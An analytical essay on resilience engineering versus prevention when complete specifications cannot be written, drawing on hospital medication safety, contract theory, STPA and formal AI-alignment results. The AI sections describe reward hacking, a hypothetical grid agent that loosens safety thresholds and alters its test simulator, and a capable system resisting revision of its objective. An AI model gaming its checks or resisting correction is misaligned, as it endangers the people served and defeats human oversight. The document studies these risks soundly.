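# Resilience Engineering versus Prevention When a Complete Specification Is Out of Reach

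## The claim and the objection

Resilience engineering is a research field and a practice concerned with how systems, and especially the people who run them, adapt to disturbances that the designers did not foresee. It took shape in the 2000s among researchers who studied accidents and human error. Many of its cases come from emergency departments, space mission control and the engineering teams behind large web services. Its adherents would put more of a limited supply of effort into noticing failures early, limiting the damage and adapting, while more traditional safety and reliability engineers would put more into preventing failures. The two sides disagree most about cases where a system is so complicated, or changes so quickly, that nobody can write down beforehand everything the system must and must not do.

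### The terms, shown on a hospital

In a hospital, a doctor prescribes a drug, a pharmacist prepares and dispenses it, and a nurse gives it to the patient. Between these steps, staff transcribe prescriptions and order and stock drugs, and each profession has to pass the work along correctly.

A *specification* is a statement, made in advance, of what a system must and must not do. The nurse's step has a short one, the "five rights": the right patient, drug, dose, route and time. At the hospital described in *Efficiency and Usability of a Near Field Communication-Enabled Tablet for Medication Administration*, nurses scan the barcodes on the medicine and the patient's wristband before they give a dose. If the medicine does not match the doctor's order, the scanner sounds an alarm or shows a light.

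Scanning is a small part of *verification*, which means checking that a system meets its specification. (*Formal verification* does this by mathematical proof.) *Validation* means checking that the specification itself says what people need. The five rights fall short here because they define the "right dose" as whatever dose the doctor ordered, and *Medication-related adverse events in health care* reports that about 7% of prescriptions contain errors. A nurse can therefore pass every scan and still harm the patient. A *complete specification* would correctly judge the system's behaviour in every situation it will meet, including when the prescription is wrong.

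*Prevention* is work that makes a failure less likely to happen. Barcode scanning is imperfect prevention because, as *Conceptual Framework of the Impact of Health Technology on Healthcare System* points out, barcodes tear and batteries run flat. A stronger example involves vincristine, a chemotherapy drug meant to be given into a vein. If someone injects it into the fluid around the spinal cord, the patient nearly always dies, according to *Eliminating vincristine administration events* (2017), a notice from The Joint Commission, the body that accredits American hospitals. The mistake happens because some patients also receive other chemotherapy drugs that are injected into the spine by syringe. A syringe of vincristine within reach during a spinal treatment is a *hazard*, a state of the system that can lead to an unacceptable loss. Pharmacists can remove this hazard by diluting the drug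 in a small drip bag. For an adult, the bag holds 50 millilitres, far too much to inject into the spine by accident.

*Detection* means noticing that a failure has begun or is near, and *recovery* means limiting the loss once a failure has begun and restoring service. *Accidental High-dose Intrathecal Treatment* (Celkan and Çifçi Sunamak, 2020) describes a three-year-old boy who received 35 milligrams of methotrexate into the spine instead of 12. Staff noticed after about an hour. Doctors can still try treatments at that point, such as folinic acid, which counteracts methotrexate. If the drug is vincristine, they can do very little, and the few survivors have had devastating nerve damage. A failure is *unrecoverable* if no later action can reduce the loss, and injecting vincristine into the spine comes close to that.

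Prevention and resilience work often address the same hazard. Anaesthetists have injected tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, into the spine by mistake because its ampoule looked just like the anaesthetic's. *Accidental intrathecal injection of tranexamic acid* reports that the manufacturer changed how the ampoules look, and recommends washing out the spinal fluid early if the mistake still happens.

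Two terms remain, and a hurricane separates them well. *Robustness* is the ability to withstand disturbances that the designers foresaw; *resilience* is the ability to adapt to disturbances that they did not. In September 2024 Hurricane Helene damaged a factory in North Carolina that made about 60% of the intravenous fluids used in the United States. Gorgens, Alshadad and colleagues (2026), in *The impact on healthcare facilities of the 2024 IV fluids shortage*, surveyed experts at 17 hospitals. All 17 hospitals had emergency plans for supply shortages, though only seven of those plans mentioned intravenous fluids. About half had backup suppliers, which is robustness, and no backup supplier delivered enough to end a hospital's shortage. What got the hospitals through was adaptation. Staff switched patients to tablets and drinks, gave drugs by direct injection instead of by drip, and cut their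 use of fluids by an average of 40%. (The survey went to 200 people, so these figures are rough.)

Firmer numbers come from *Resource management and clinical outcomes during a national intravenous fluid shortage* (Johnson, Fox and colleagues, 2026), which compared 15,847 admissions to the University of Utah Hospital from before and after it began to ration fluid. Fluid use fell from 5.5 to 3.5 bags per admission. Deaths did not change significantly, and kidney injury became slightly more common. The study had no comparison hospital, so other changes that autumn may have affected the results.

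The Utah staff worked from national shortage guidelines that their own institution had helped write, so not all of their response was improvised. The shortage was also not an *unforeseeable failure*, meaning one that no affordable analysis would have identified beforehand. It was the tenth severe shortage of intravenous fluids since 2001, and in 2017 another hurricane had damaged three of the same company's fluid factories in Puerto Rico. Several experts in the survey wanted more suppliers and factories. The hospitals coped well, which supports the case for resilience, but a critic can ask why one factory in a hurricane's path still made most of the country's supply.

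### The claim

The argument for moving effort away from prevention has five steps.

1. The attention of the people who build and run a system is finite.
2. The situations that the system may meet outrun that attention.
3. So any specification they write will have gaps.
4. So some failures will be unforeseeable.
5. So effort should move from prevention towards detection, recovery and adaptation.

The first step owes much to Herbert Simon, the economist and psychologist who studied how people decide with limited time and knowledge. In a 1993 passage reprinted in Farnam Street's *The Inevitable Failure of Organizational Planning*, Simon wrote that managers never have enough time or attention for everything that might happen, so they have to keep revising their priorities.

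*From Safety-I to Safety-II* (Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite, 2015) gives hospital examples of the second and third steps. A clinical guideline on headache or asthma can run to fifty pages or more, and an emergency doctor who read and applied all of it for every such patient would have almost no time left to treat anyone. Some public health systems have more than 2,000 policies formally in force. Hospitals also change faster than anyone can finish describing them. David Woods, another founder of resilience engineering, has built a general theory on the same two facts, finite resources and constant change.

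Step four is slightly weaker than it looks, because a gap in the written rules does not always lead to an unforeseeable failure. Many gaps are harmless, and a modest analysis would find some of the others. Ten of the 17 hospitals in the survey, for example, had no plan for a fluid shortage that anyone could have foreseen. Still, it is easy to accept the weaker claim that, in a large system with a long life, some failure will get past every practical analysis.

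Unlike the other four, the last step is a claim about priorities, and it does not follow from them alone. The four don't establish how many failures are unforeseeable, how much harm those failures do compared with foreseeable ones, or how much an extra hour of each kind of work achieves. Somebody could accept all four and still spend every spare hour on drip bags. The case for shifting effort also depends heavily on where it goes now, since a hospital that does little except write rules has more reason to shift than one with no rules for vincristine.

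Finite attention also limits both resilience and prevention. Drills, spare staff and people on call take time and money. Wildavsky and Wildavsky, who are sympathetic to resilience, acknowledge in *Risk and Safety* that it requires less predictive power but large stocks of general resources such as knowledge, wealth and organisational capacity.

### The objection

Critics make two separate objections. One is that preventable failures get neglected, and the vincristine record shows how that can happen. Pharmacists and safety specialists recommended diluting the drug in 2001, and the Joint Commission issued an alert in 2005. In 2016 NCCN, an alliance of American cancer centres, launched a campaign for drip bags. It counted 125 known deaths since the 1960s, yet only about half of the institutions answering its survey used the bags in all their treatment settings. Patient Safety Solutions' *Just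 Bag It Campaign Success Story* (2017) cites a 2013 tally of 120 cases of death or severe nerve damage from syringes and none from bags. The tally does not give the number of doses by each method, so it cannot yield a rate, but the mechanism is plain. The bags cost only pennies more. One doctor in the campaign told MDedge, a medical news site, that the error was so rare that "the motivation for change is just not there". By 2021, 94% of hospitals in an American survey reported full compliance.

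The people in that story neglected the drip bag because the error was rare and they had other things to do, not because they were enthusiastic about resilience. Their neglect illustrates step one of the claim. The critics fear that a doctrine that plays down prevention will make such delays more common, or that people who trust in recovery will take more chances. The International Risk Governance Center's guide to resilience (IRGC, 2018) lists the second possibility among resilience's drawbacks.

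The other complaint is that skill at recovery is useless against failures that cannot be recovered from, however rare they are. Short (1990), in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, raised this worry about the biosphere, asking whether damage to it might already have passed "tipping points" beyond which it could not recover. But if a failure is both unrecoverable and unforeseeable, nobody can write a rule against it either. The remaining options are to detect the hazard before it causes a loss, or to be cautious in general by building something smaller or simpler, or not building it.

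### Where the two positions come from

In April 1979, just after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky contrasted "anticipation" with "resilience" in *Trial Without Error* (Wildavsky, 1979), a letter to the magazine *American Scientist*. He argued that a society that forbids any trial that lacks a guarantee against error will stop learning. He proposed guarding only against the most likely or most dangerous evils and countering the rest as they came.

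Wildavsky's *Searching for Safety* (1988) developed the letter's argument into a theory. Wildavsky defines anticipation as central control that tries to predict and prevent dangers before they do damage. Resilience is "the capacity to cope with unanticipated dangers after they have become manifest", a definition quoted in *Resilience vs. Anticipation* (2007). Wildavsky thought resilience was usually better but accepted that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. According to Short, Wildavsky prefers anticipation only when people can predict the change well and know what to do about it, and still leans towards resilience when just one of these conditions holds. Spinal vincristine meets both, so under Wildavsky's own rule the drip bag is the better choice.

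Short thought the rule was too narrow. Governments that monitored public health before they knew what they would find had helped to lower death rates, and Wildavsky's preferences left little room for that kind of anticipation.

Resilience engineering came later and from different people. Erik Hollnagel, Woods and Nancy Leveson edited its founding book in 2006. In the book's *Prologue*, Woods and Hollnagel complained that hindsight had dominated safety work, with organisations waiting for an accident and then trying to stop it from happening again. The new field also changed the meaning of "resilience". *The four cornerstones of resilience engineering* defines a resilient system as one that can adjust "prior to, during, or following changes and disturbances". *Resilience is a Verb* (Woods, 2018) lists what resilient systems can do and puts anticipation first, though Wildavsky had treated anticipation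 as the opposite of resilience. Woods (2015) sorted the definitions in use and found that other writers use the word for a simple return to normal or as a synonym for robustness. Many arguments about whether resilience neglects prevention depend on which of these meanings the speaker has in mind.

Hollnagel later restated the contrast as one between two ideas of safety. In *Safety-I*, safety means that as few things as possible go wrong, and managers pursue it by finding and removing causes of failure or putting up barriers. In *Safety-II*, safety is the ability to succeed under varying conditions, so that as many things as possible go right. If one operation in 10,000 fails, a Safety-I manager studies that one, while a Safety-II manager also studies how people made the other 9,999 work. Leveson and the safety researcher Dominic Cooper have criticised the scheme.

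The objection applies directly to one piece of advice in the 2015 paper. Hollnagel and colleagues tell managers to choose events to study by frequency rather than severity, because small, common events are easier to understand and may cost more in total. A hospital that followed this advice strictly would hardly ever study vincristine errors. But Hollnagel and colleagues also tell managers to stay alert to the possibility of failure, and they grant that most harmful events in health care are still simple enough for the older methods.

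The dispute is very much alive among software engineers. Lorin Hochstein, a reliability engineer and a self-described fan of resilience engineering, has published *Traditional versus resilience engineering views*, a table of differences over where to spend "scarce engineering cycles". Six of its sixteen rows, reworded:

| Subject | Traditional focus | Resilience engineering focus |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | Preventing repeats, so that each new one is novel | Handling the novel ones better |
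| Quality sought | Robustness | Resilience |
| Model of the system | Making it accurate | Repairing the errors it is bound to contain |
| Way of working | Better processes, and keeping to them | More expertise |
| Variation in what people do | A liability | An asset |
| Automation | Its benefits | The risks it brings in |

This is one partisan's brainstorm, and it doesn't measure how many engineers hold either view. A team that fully achieved the traditional aim in the row on incidents would face only novel incidents, and would then need the skill in the other column.

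Few people on either side want only prevention or only resilience. Wildavsky wrote in 1979 that the choice was a matter of balance and that leaving everything to resilience would overload the capacity to respond. Hollnagel and colleagues call for combining Safety-I and Safety-II. Short, though critical, accepted that long-term safety requires taking some risks early on. The two sides disagree about where additional effort should go, and each believes the other already gets too much. Woods accuses organisations of dismissing investment in adaptation by saying that surprises are rare, that prevention is improving, and that people who responded badly should have followed the rules. On the prevention side, the vincristine campaigners were still asking hospitals in 2016 to replace a syringe with a drip bag, fifteen years after specialists had recommended it.

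## Arguments that a complete specification cannot be written

### The counting argument

The simplest argument against complete specifications is that there are too many situations to judge one by one. Suppose 50 yes-or-no conditions describe a train's situation at any moment, such as whether it is moving, whether its doors are open, and whether the rails are wet. They can combine in 2^50 ways, or about 1.1 × 10^15. A reviewer who judged one combination every second would need about 36 million years. Real systems have far more than 50 conditions, and many of those aren't yes-or-no.

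The arithmetic is right, but nobody has to review the combinations one at a time. The rule "the doors stay shut while the train moves" involves only two of the 50 conditions and applies whatever the other 48 are, so it rules out about 280 trillion combinations. John Thomas, an engineer who teaches hazard analysis, makes the same point about aircraft in *STPA intro* (2020), arguing that brute-force enumeration is a poor approach because human minds manage complexity through abstraction and hierarchy.

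Writing a complete specification therefore depends on whether people can find the rules a system needs and apply the terms in them. The train rule shows both difficulties. A sensor has to decide whether a train creeping into a platform is "moving", and whether a door that has closed on a coat strap is "shut". The rule also doesn't cover a stopped train with a carriage filling with smoke. Passengers then need the doors open, but a designer who had thought only about people falling out might have left them locked.

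The counting argument applies again when designers have no rule and work only from examples. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) describes a junction where an automatic agent controls two switches as two trains approach. There are four possible settings, and the trains crash if both turn. Suppose the designers accept any agent that rates at least three of the four settings as people do. An agent that agrees with people about the three safe settings but rates the crash highest would pass, and it would then choose the crash. With 50 switches there are about 10^15 settings, and such an agent can still pass if the test allows a single disagreement. Cross and colleagues prove that these agents can exist, not that training is likely to produce one. A rule against sending two trains onto the same stretch of track would exclude the crash for any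 number of switches.

### Finite resources and constant change

David Woods's *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* gives a general reason to expect that a specification will omit some event, such as a fire. A system's finite resources limit the range of demands it can handle, and conditions keep changing, so some events fall outside that range. As demands approach the limit, the system runs out of ways to respond, which Woods calls saturation. A brittle system then collapses suddenly, while one with graceful extensibility finds new resources and priorities and keeps going, as an emergency department does when it reorganises after a mass-casualty event.

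Finite resources do limit the range of events a system can handle. But a changing world need not produce events outside that range, because a change can be too small to matter or can affect only things irrelevant to the system. A lock that holds train doors shut at speed handles a very narrow range of events, yet decades of new timetables, fares and passengers might never produce one outside it. Woods asserts that all systems meet events beyond their limits and are generally more brittle than the people responsible for them realise. The support comes from case studies of hospitals, armies and the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*. Researchers chose cases in which something had tested the system's ability to adapt, so the cases can show the effects of surprises but not how common they are.

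The theory is also more about capacity than specifications. When 200 casualties arrive at a hospital with 20 emergency beds, "no patient with a treatable wound should bleed to death" is still the right standard, but the hospital can't meet it. Woods's argument is therefore a reason to keep spare capacity and skilled people whether or not a complete specification exists. It only indirectly supports the claim that nobody can write one.

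Erik Hollnagel challenges specifications more directly in *From protection to resilience* (2008). He calls a system *tractable* if it meets four conditions: people know the principles by which it works, they can describe it without too many details, they can write the description fairly quickly, and the system doesn't change while they write it. He thinks the last condition matters most. If analysts need six months to describe a hospital department that changes in some relevant way every month, their description is six changes out of date when they finish.

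Hollnagel reasons that written procedures for an intractable system must have gaps, that staff must fill them by adjusting what they do, and that this variation is therefore an asset. The point about speed is sound, since a description that takes longer to write than the system takes to change will always be out of date. But Hollnagel asserts that most systems of interest are in this position without offering measurements of how long descriptions take or how fast systems change.

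Describing how a system works is also different from stating what it must not do. Nobody could keep a full description of a hospital current, with all its rotas, workarounds and informal agreements. But a rule against having a syringe of vincristine in the room during a spinal injection doesn't go out of date when the rota changes. Hollnagel also concludes that managers cannot achieve safety through constraints, which goes too far, because supplying vincristine in a drip bag is a constraint and it works. Elsewhere in the same paper, however, Hollnagel accepts that engineers must design the technical parts of a system in detail beforehand, and asks them to complement this "safety by design" with good management.

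Rules can also go out of date because the system changes what their words mean. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, imagines designers who train an AI system to be "transparent", meaning that it explains its reasoning clearly. Later the system becomes able to write clear, convincing explanations that don't match how it reached its answers. "Transparent" now has two meanings, and the original rule doesn't distinguish between them. Spizzirri attributes the problem to freezing a specification rather than writing one, and grants that the argument doesn't rule out every conceivable fixed specification. A designer who foresaw the difference could have required from the start that explanations match the reasoning, although checking that requirement would be hard.

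### Incomplete contracts

Economists and lawyers have studied the same difficulty in contracts for decades. A *complete contingent contract* would state what each party must do, and what each receives, in every possible circumstance. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) illustrates how far real contracts fall short of this, using a seemingly complete agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The parties presumably don't mean that the seller must deliver after a hurricane has wiped out the crop, or that the buyer must pay for rotten peas.

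Some gaps exist because nobody thought of the circumstance, and others because a court couldn't verify whether it had occurred. Many are deliberate, because thinking costs money. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a hurricane ruins the crop before Tuesday, and that the quarrel afterwards would cost the parties $500. A clause that prevents the quarrel is worth 50 cents. If a lawyer charges $100 to think of it and write it down, the parties do better without it. In general, a clause is worth having when

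p × r > c

where p is the probability of the circumstance, r is the loss that remains if the parties deal with it only when it happens, and c is the cost of thinking of the clause and drafting it. An awkward feature of this calculation is that the parties don't know p and r until they have done some of the thinking. They have to decide how long to search before they know what they will find.

Part of the search can also be wasted effort, as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note, citing 2009 work by the economist Jean Tirole. Each party has a reason to protect itself by looking for circumstances in which the contract would make it pay the other. This effort can shift money between them without making the deal more valuable, so both may be better off with a contract that has gaps.

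This reasoning depends on r being small. The buyer and seller of peas can settle up afterwards, so they lose little by waiting. If the loss is unrecoverable, r is the entire loss. A clause that removes a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $10 million is worth $10,000, which justifies paying a lawyer $100 for it. The economics of costly thought therefore justifies leaving gaps around failures that people can repair cheaply, and thinking harder about unrecoverable ones.

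Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that people who build AI systems are in the same position as people who draft contracts. In reinforcement learning, designers write a reward function that scores the system's behaviour, and the system learns to score highly. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to spin in circles around the targets that earned points instead of finishing the race. Designers overlook some circumstances, try to save engineering effort, and don't know how to score some of the things they care about. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore call misspecified rewards "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". They argue by analogy rather than proof, but the analogy is close because people have the same limits when they write contracts and reward functions.

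Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also apply two remedies for incomplete contracts to reward functions. Under *planned renegotiation*, the parties sign a contract with gaps and expect to revise it when they know more. Designers can likewise plan to revise a reward function. The other remedy is to let a third party fill the gaps. Suppose a worker is hired to carry boxes across a room, and a vase later appears in the way. The contract doesn't mention vases, but the worker walks around it, knowing that a court, an employer or the neighbours would object to the breakage. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will ignore the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that AI systems will need some way to consult outside rules as the worker does. They don't want designers to build in a fixed list of norms, because they consider a complete list as impossible to write as a complete contract. For example,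 the right action might change if the vase were sacred, or if the boxes held medical equipment that somebody needed urgently.

Both remedies can fail. Designers can revise a reward function only if the system lets them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield warn that a sufficiently capable system might resist, much as a contractor demands payment before giving up a favourable term. A third party prevents harm only if the agent can predict its verdict, because a court that rules after the vase has broken can only award damages.

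### What happens to the things an objective leaves out

Contract theory also shows that rewarding the measurable part of a job can make the rest of it worse. If a school pays teachers by their pupils' test scores, the teachers have a reason to drill for the test and neglect creative problem-solving, so a flat salary may work better.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove an extreme version of this for machines. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, and limited resources force trade-offs between them. The person gives a machine a *proxy objective*, a measurable stand-in for what the person wants, which covers only some of those attributes. The machine then keeps raising its score on the proxy for as long as it can.

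For example, suppose a website's true value is its advertising revenue x plus its users' well-being y, each on its own scale. Limited resources keep both scores below 5 and require that (5 − x)(5 − y) be at least 4. The site starts with revenue at 1 and well-being at 4, and the machine optimizes only revenue.

| Revenue (in the proxy) | Well-being (left out) | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 |
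| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 4.5 | −3 | 1.5 |
| 4.9 | −35 | −30.1 |
| 4.99 | −395 | −390.01 |

At first, each small increase in revenue reduces well-being by only a quarter as much, and the true value rises. When revenue and well-being are both 3, the loss equals the gain. By the time revenue reaches 4.9, each further small increase reduces well-being by 400 times as much, and the machine still makes the trade because its objective doesn't include well-being.

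Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a machine optimizing any fixed proxy that leaves out at least one attribute can drive the true value below any level, provided that two conditions hold. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either physically impossible or worse than any chosen level. Second, the omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough.

The theorem depends heavily on the condition about how far an attribute can fall. If well-being on the website could never drop below 1, the true value would end at 5, where it started. Omitting an attribute is disastrous only if that attribute can get much worse. The theorem also assumes a machine that never stops and can complete every trade.

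Updating the proxy can help. In the worst case, a machine might destroy a great deal of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue before anyone reacted, and only switching it off at once would guarantee against this. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the machine wastes nothing, so it reduces well-being only as far as it must to raise revenue. The person checks on the machine at regular intervals and each time sets its goal to whatever currently yields the most value for the resources it uses. On the website, the goal is revenue until both scores reach 3, and then the person halts the machine. If it overshoots to a revenue of 4, the person switches the goal to well-being. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that each such step is an improvement if the checks are frequent enough for the machine's speed.

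This result gives the resilience side theoretical support, because a person who watches and corrects can succeed where any fixed proxy with the same omissions would fail. But the proof has demanding premises. The person must be able to observe the omitted attributes, and people often omit an attribute precisely because they can't measure it. The machine must not obstruct the correction. Lost well-being must also be recoverable, as it always is in the model. In a system with unrecoverable failures, correction after an overshoot would come too late.

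Including every attribute doesn't remove the danger either, because a proxy can weigh the attributes wrongly. Cross and colleagues studied such proxies in response to Neth, who had pointed out that the model considers only proxies with something missing. In the website example, counting a unit of well-being as worth 1/400 of a unit of revenue leads to revenue of 4.9 and well-being of −35. Counting well-being at a quarter of its true worth does much less harm. It leads to revenue of 4 and well-being of 1, for a true value of 5 where 6 was possible. So an imperfect specification can be good enough if its errors are modest and the trade-offs are not too steep.

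### How long a safe objective would have to be

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information an objective must contain before a very capable agent can safely pursue it. They consider objectives that score outcomes rather than scoring the agent's actions directly. The designers write the objective before they know what the agent will be able to bring about. The agent then learns all about its environment and does whatever scores best.

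Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. Its objective rewards few outages and good results in periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when sensor readings cross a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It also alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. These changes put the grid at serious risk of a catastrophic blackout. Marklund and colleagues accept that designers could forbid either trick once they had thought of it, but worry that there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

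Their theorem puts a lower bound on the information that a safe objective must contain about what the designers want:

bits ≥ D / a

The number a describes how achievable outcomes are. For any one outcome, there is some probability that a capable agent could bring it about, averaged over the environments it might face, and a is the highest such probability. The number D grows as safe outcomes become rarer. Its formula is

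D = v log₂(v/q) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − q))

where v is the lowest acceptable average value. To get q, take the average true value that the agent would produce by pursuing an arbitrary objective, and add half a standard deviation.

The division by a accounts for safe outcomes that the agent can't reach. If any given outcome is achievable only one time in a million, naming a single safe outcome is useless, because the agent almost certainly can't reach it. The designers need to list about a million safe outcomes so that at least one will probably be available.

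The minimum size of the objective depends heavily on the inputs. With v at 0.5 and q at 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If a is one in a billion, the objective needs at least 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which is the size of an ordinary computer file. Marklund and colleagues arrive at a far larger size. They suppose that specifying one outcome (the whole future sequence of requests, data and logs) takes terabytes, and that the plan needs millions or billions of outcomes. But for D to equal even one terabyte, q would have to be about 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion. Safe outcomes may well be that rare, since most possible sequences of logs are gibberish, but the theorem assumes this rarity and doesn't prove it.

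A more serious problem is that the theorem treats the values of different outcomes as independent, so learning that one outcome is terrible would not help predict the value of any other. Two days on the railway that differ only in the colour of one passenger's hat would have unrelated values, and a general rule about doors would be useless. The counting argument failed because one rule can cover trillions of cases, and this assumption rules that out.

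Marklund and colleagues recognise the limitation and prove another version, in which outcomes in the same group have the same value and the values of different groups are independent. The formula stays the same except that a is now the probability of reaching a group, so the bound is much smaller if groups are easy to reach. Marklund and colleagues argue that a group should be about as hard to reach as any outcome in it, which would keep the bound enormous.

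That holds if the outcomes in a group are always achievable together or not at all, but fails if they are achievable on different occasions. If a group contains a million outcomes, each independently achievable one time in a million, the agent can reach at least one of them about 63% of the time, and the bound falls by a factor of more than 600,000. "The train runs all day and its doors stay shut whenever it moves" describes a group of this kind. Different passengers turn up and different signals turn red each day, so any exact sequence of events is almost never achievable, even though keeping the doors shut is achievable every day.

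The theorem shows that a safe objective becomes too long to write if the value of outcomes has little pattern for a rule to capture. Human values clearly have some pattern, but nobody has measured how much, so the theorem leaves open whether a safe objective is too long. It also doesn't cover rules about actions, such as one against the agent editing the simulator.

The main remedy Marklund and colleagues propose is a less capable agent. They prove that, under a mild condition, even a tiny amount of information is enough to find some objective that makes an agent do better than one that knows nothing, as long as the agent doesn't optimise that objective too hard. They call this Goldilocks' law. Developers already do something similar when they stop training early or keep a model close to the one they started from. For the website, it would mean a machine that could raise revenue to 3 and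 no further. The proof doesn't show where that point lies, and a weaker agent also does less good. They also suggest that the agent could keep learning what people want while it works, which resembles the updating in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model.

Limiting an agent's capability is a form of prevention that doesn't require a complete specification. So even a convincing proof that nobody can write a complete specification would not, on its own, be a reason to move effort from prevention to recovery.

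### Specifying only what must not happen

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, would have designers list the states that must not occur instead of specifying the right verdict on every situation. Her *Safety-III* defines safety as freedom from losses that the system's stakeholders find unacceptable, and directs the engineering at hazards. Thomas (2013) points out in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* that designers can control a hazard even when the loss also depends on things outside their control. A food manufacturer can't control everything that happens to its products after the sale, but it can avoid selling any that contain pathogens.

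Leveson's method for finding the rules is called Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA. It has four steps, which Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, sets out:

1. Analysts name the losses and hazards and decide where the system ends and its environment begins.
2. They draw the control structure, which shows who or what commands each part of the system.
3. They ask when each command, or its absence, would cause a hazard.
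4. They look for scenarios that could bring this about.

The third step asks about every command in four ways. Here they are for a train's "open the doors" command:

| Way the command can be hazardous | Example | Rule that follows |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | The train has stopped, a carriage is on fire and the doors stay locked | Open the doors if there is an emergency and the train has stopped |
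| Somebody gives it | The doors open between stations at full speed | Never open the doors while the train is moving |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | The doors open just before the train comes to rest at the platform | Open the doors only after the train has stopped |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The doors start to close on someone who is boarding | Hold the doors open until the doorway is clear |

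Asking about a missing command reveals the fire that the original rule overlooked. Searching for scenarios can then reveal causes that don't involve a broken part. In an example from Thomas, a pilot raises the aircraft's nose at low airspeed, believing the automatic throttle will engage and add thrust. The cockpit gives too little feedback to correct that belief.

This greatly reduces the number of cases to judge. For a train with 20 commands, the analysts have 80 questions to answer. If each answer depends on five yes-or-no conditions, there are 2,560 cases, which take about 43 hours to judge at one a minute. The full list would take 36 million years at one a second. The reduction depends on choosing the right five conditions out of 50, and the analysts can still miss a case that involves a condition nobody considered relevant.

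Hazards also change more slowly than the systems that produce them, which answers much of Hollnagel's point about speed. Hospitals have changed greatly in the past fifty years, but "a patient receives the wrong drug" is still a hazard. A barrier at the hazard can also stop failures that begin in ways nobody foresaw. A pharmacist who puts vincristine in a drip bag doesn't need to know whether the next mistake will start with a mislabelled tray, a new doctor or a change of schedule. Prevention can therefore work against some unforeseeable failures, which weakens an important part of the argument for resilience.

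Analysts can still leave hazards off the initial list. Leveson (2013), in *STPA Primer*, describes the method as a search for scenarios that lead to hazards the analysts have already identified. If nobody names a loss at the start, analysts won't look for its causes in the later steps. A list of forbidden states also leaves out most of what a system is for. For example, a train that never leaves the depot obeys every rule about moving trains but transports nobody. Analysts can count a failed mission as a loss, which Thomas's definition allows, but the more of the system's purpose they include, the closer they come to writing the full specification.

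Preventing one hazard can also make another possible. Airlines lock cockpit doors to keep attackers out. In 2015 the co-pilot of a Germanwings airliner waited until the captain had left the cockpit, locked the door and flew the aircraft into a mountain. Leveson discusses the case and still defends the lock, because an attack from the cabin is more likely. But the lock also left the captain no chance to recover the situation.

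Other hazards arise when a system changes after the analysis. Leveson describes a hospital that introduced a new type of surgery for which patients needed a particular drug beforehand. The nurse had never had to give it in similar operations, and nobody told the nurse that this had changed. Everyone involved thought that somebody else was giving the drug, and the electronic record didn't show whose job it was. Patients missed the drug three times before investigators used Leveson's methods and found these causes. Any list of hazards would have included "a patient doesn't receive a necessary drug", but the hospital had created a new way for this to happen without noticing.

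It is hard to say how many hazards and causes STPA misses. The slides *UMich Aero Lecture* refer to controlled studies in which STPA found more causes than older techniques did. This is a good reason to prefer STPA, but comparing two methods can't reveal what both missed. Researchers have found gaps even in the specifications of software that its developers had verified by mathematical proof.

Leveson doesn't claim that hazard analysis can be complete. Leveson says engineers keep people in systems partly because nobody can define the safe action for every situation in advance. Those people can adapt only if the designers have given them timely information about the hazard and some means of acting on it. The tsunami at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant flooded electrical equipment in the basement, and highly trained operators lost their instruments and controls. Leveson believes that modern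 hazard analysis can catch design flaws of that kind, but concedes that designing for the unforeseen may sometimes be impossible and that resilience "will always be limited".

Hazard lists work less well for the kind of agent in the two theorems than for trains. A hazard missing from a train's list does harm only if events happen to lead to it, but strong optimisation can steer an agent straight into a dangerous state that its designers forgot to forbid. For example, if the designers of the grid software forbid it to loosen the safety thresholds, the next-best score may come from some other change that they didn't think of.

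## Models of how to divide effort between prevention and recovery

People who know that their specification has gaps still have to decide whether to put the next hour of work into prevention or recovery. Computer scientists, economists, safety engineers and others have modeled this choice. The models are small enough to work through by hand, and their results differ mainly because of different assumptions about which failures prevention can stop and which losses recovery can undo.

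### Availability and fast repair

Engineers who run computer services often judge them by *availability*, the fraction of the time that a system is working:

availability = MTTF / (MTTF + MTTR)

Mean time to failure (MTTF) is the average time a system runs before it fails, and mean time to repair (MTTR) is the average time it then takes to get working again. A system that runs for 1,000 hours and needs 10 hours of repair has an availability of 1,000/1,010, or 99.0%. If its engineers double the time to failure, availability rises to 2,000/2,010, or 99.5%. If they halve the repair time instead, it rises to 1,000/1,005, which is the same.

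In the early 2000s, researchers at Stanford and Berkeley built a programme called *recovery-oriented computing* on this symmetry. *Recovery Oriented Computing* (Patterson et al., 2002) describes hardware faults, software bugs and operator errors as "facts to be coped with, not problems to be solved". *Toward Recovery-Oriented Computing* (Fox, 2002) says that most earlier work had tried to make the time to failure approach infinity. Vendors advertised 99.999% availability, which is about five minutes of downtime a year according to the project's page, *Recovery-Oriented Computing (ROC)*. Well-managed servers were down for 8 to 80 hours a year.

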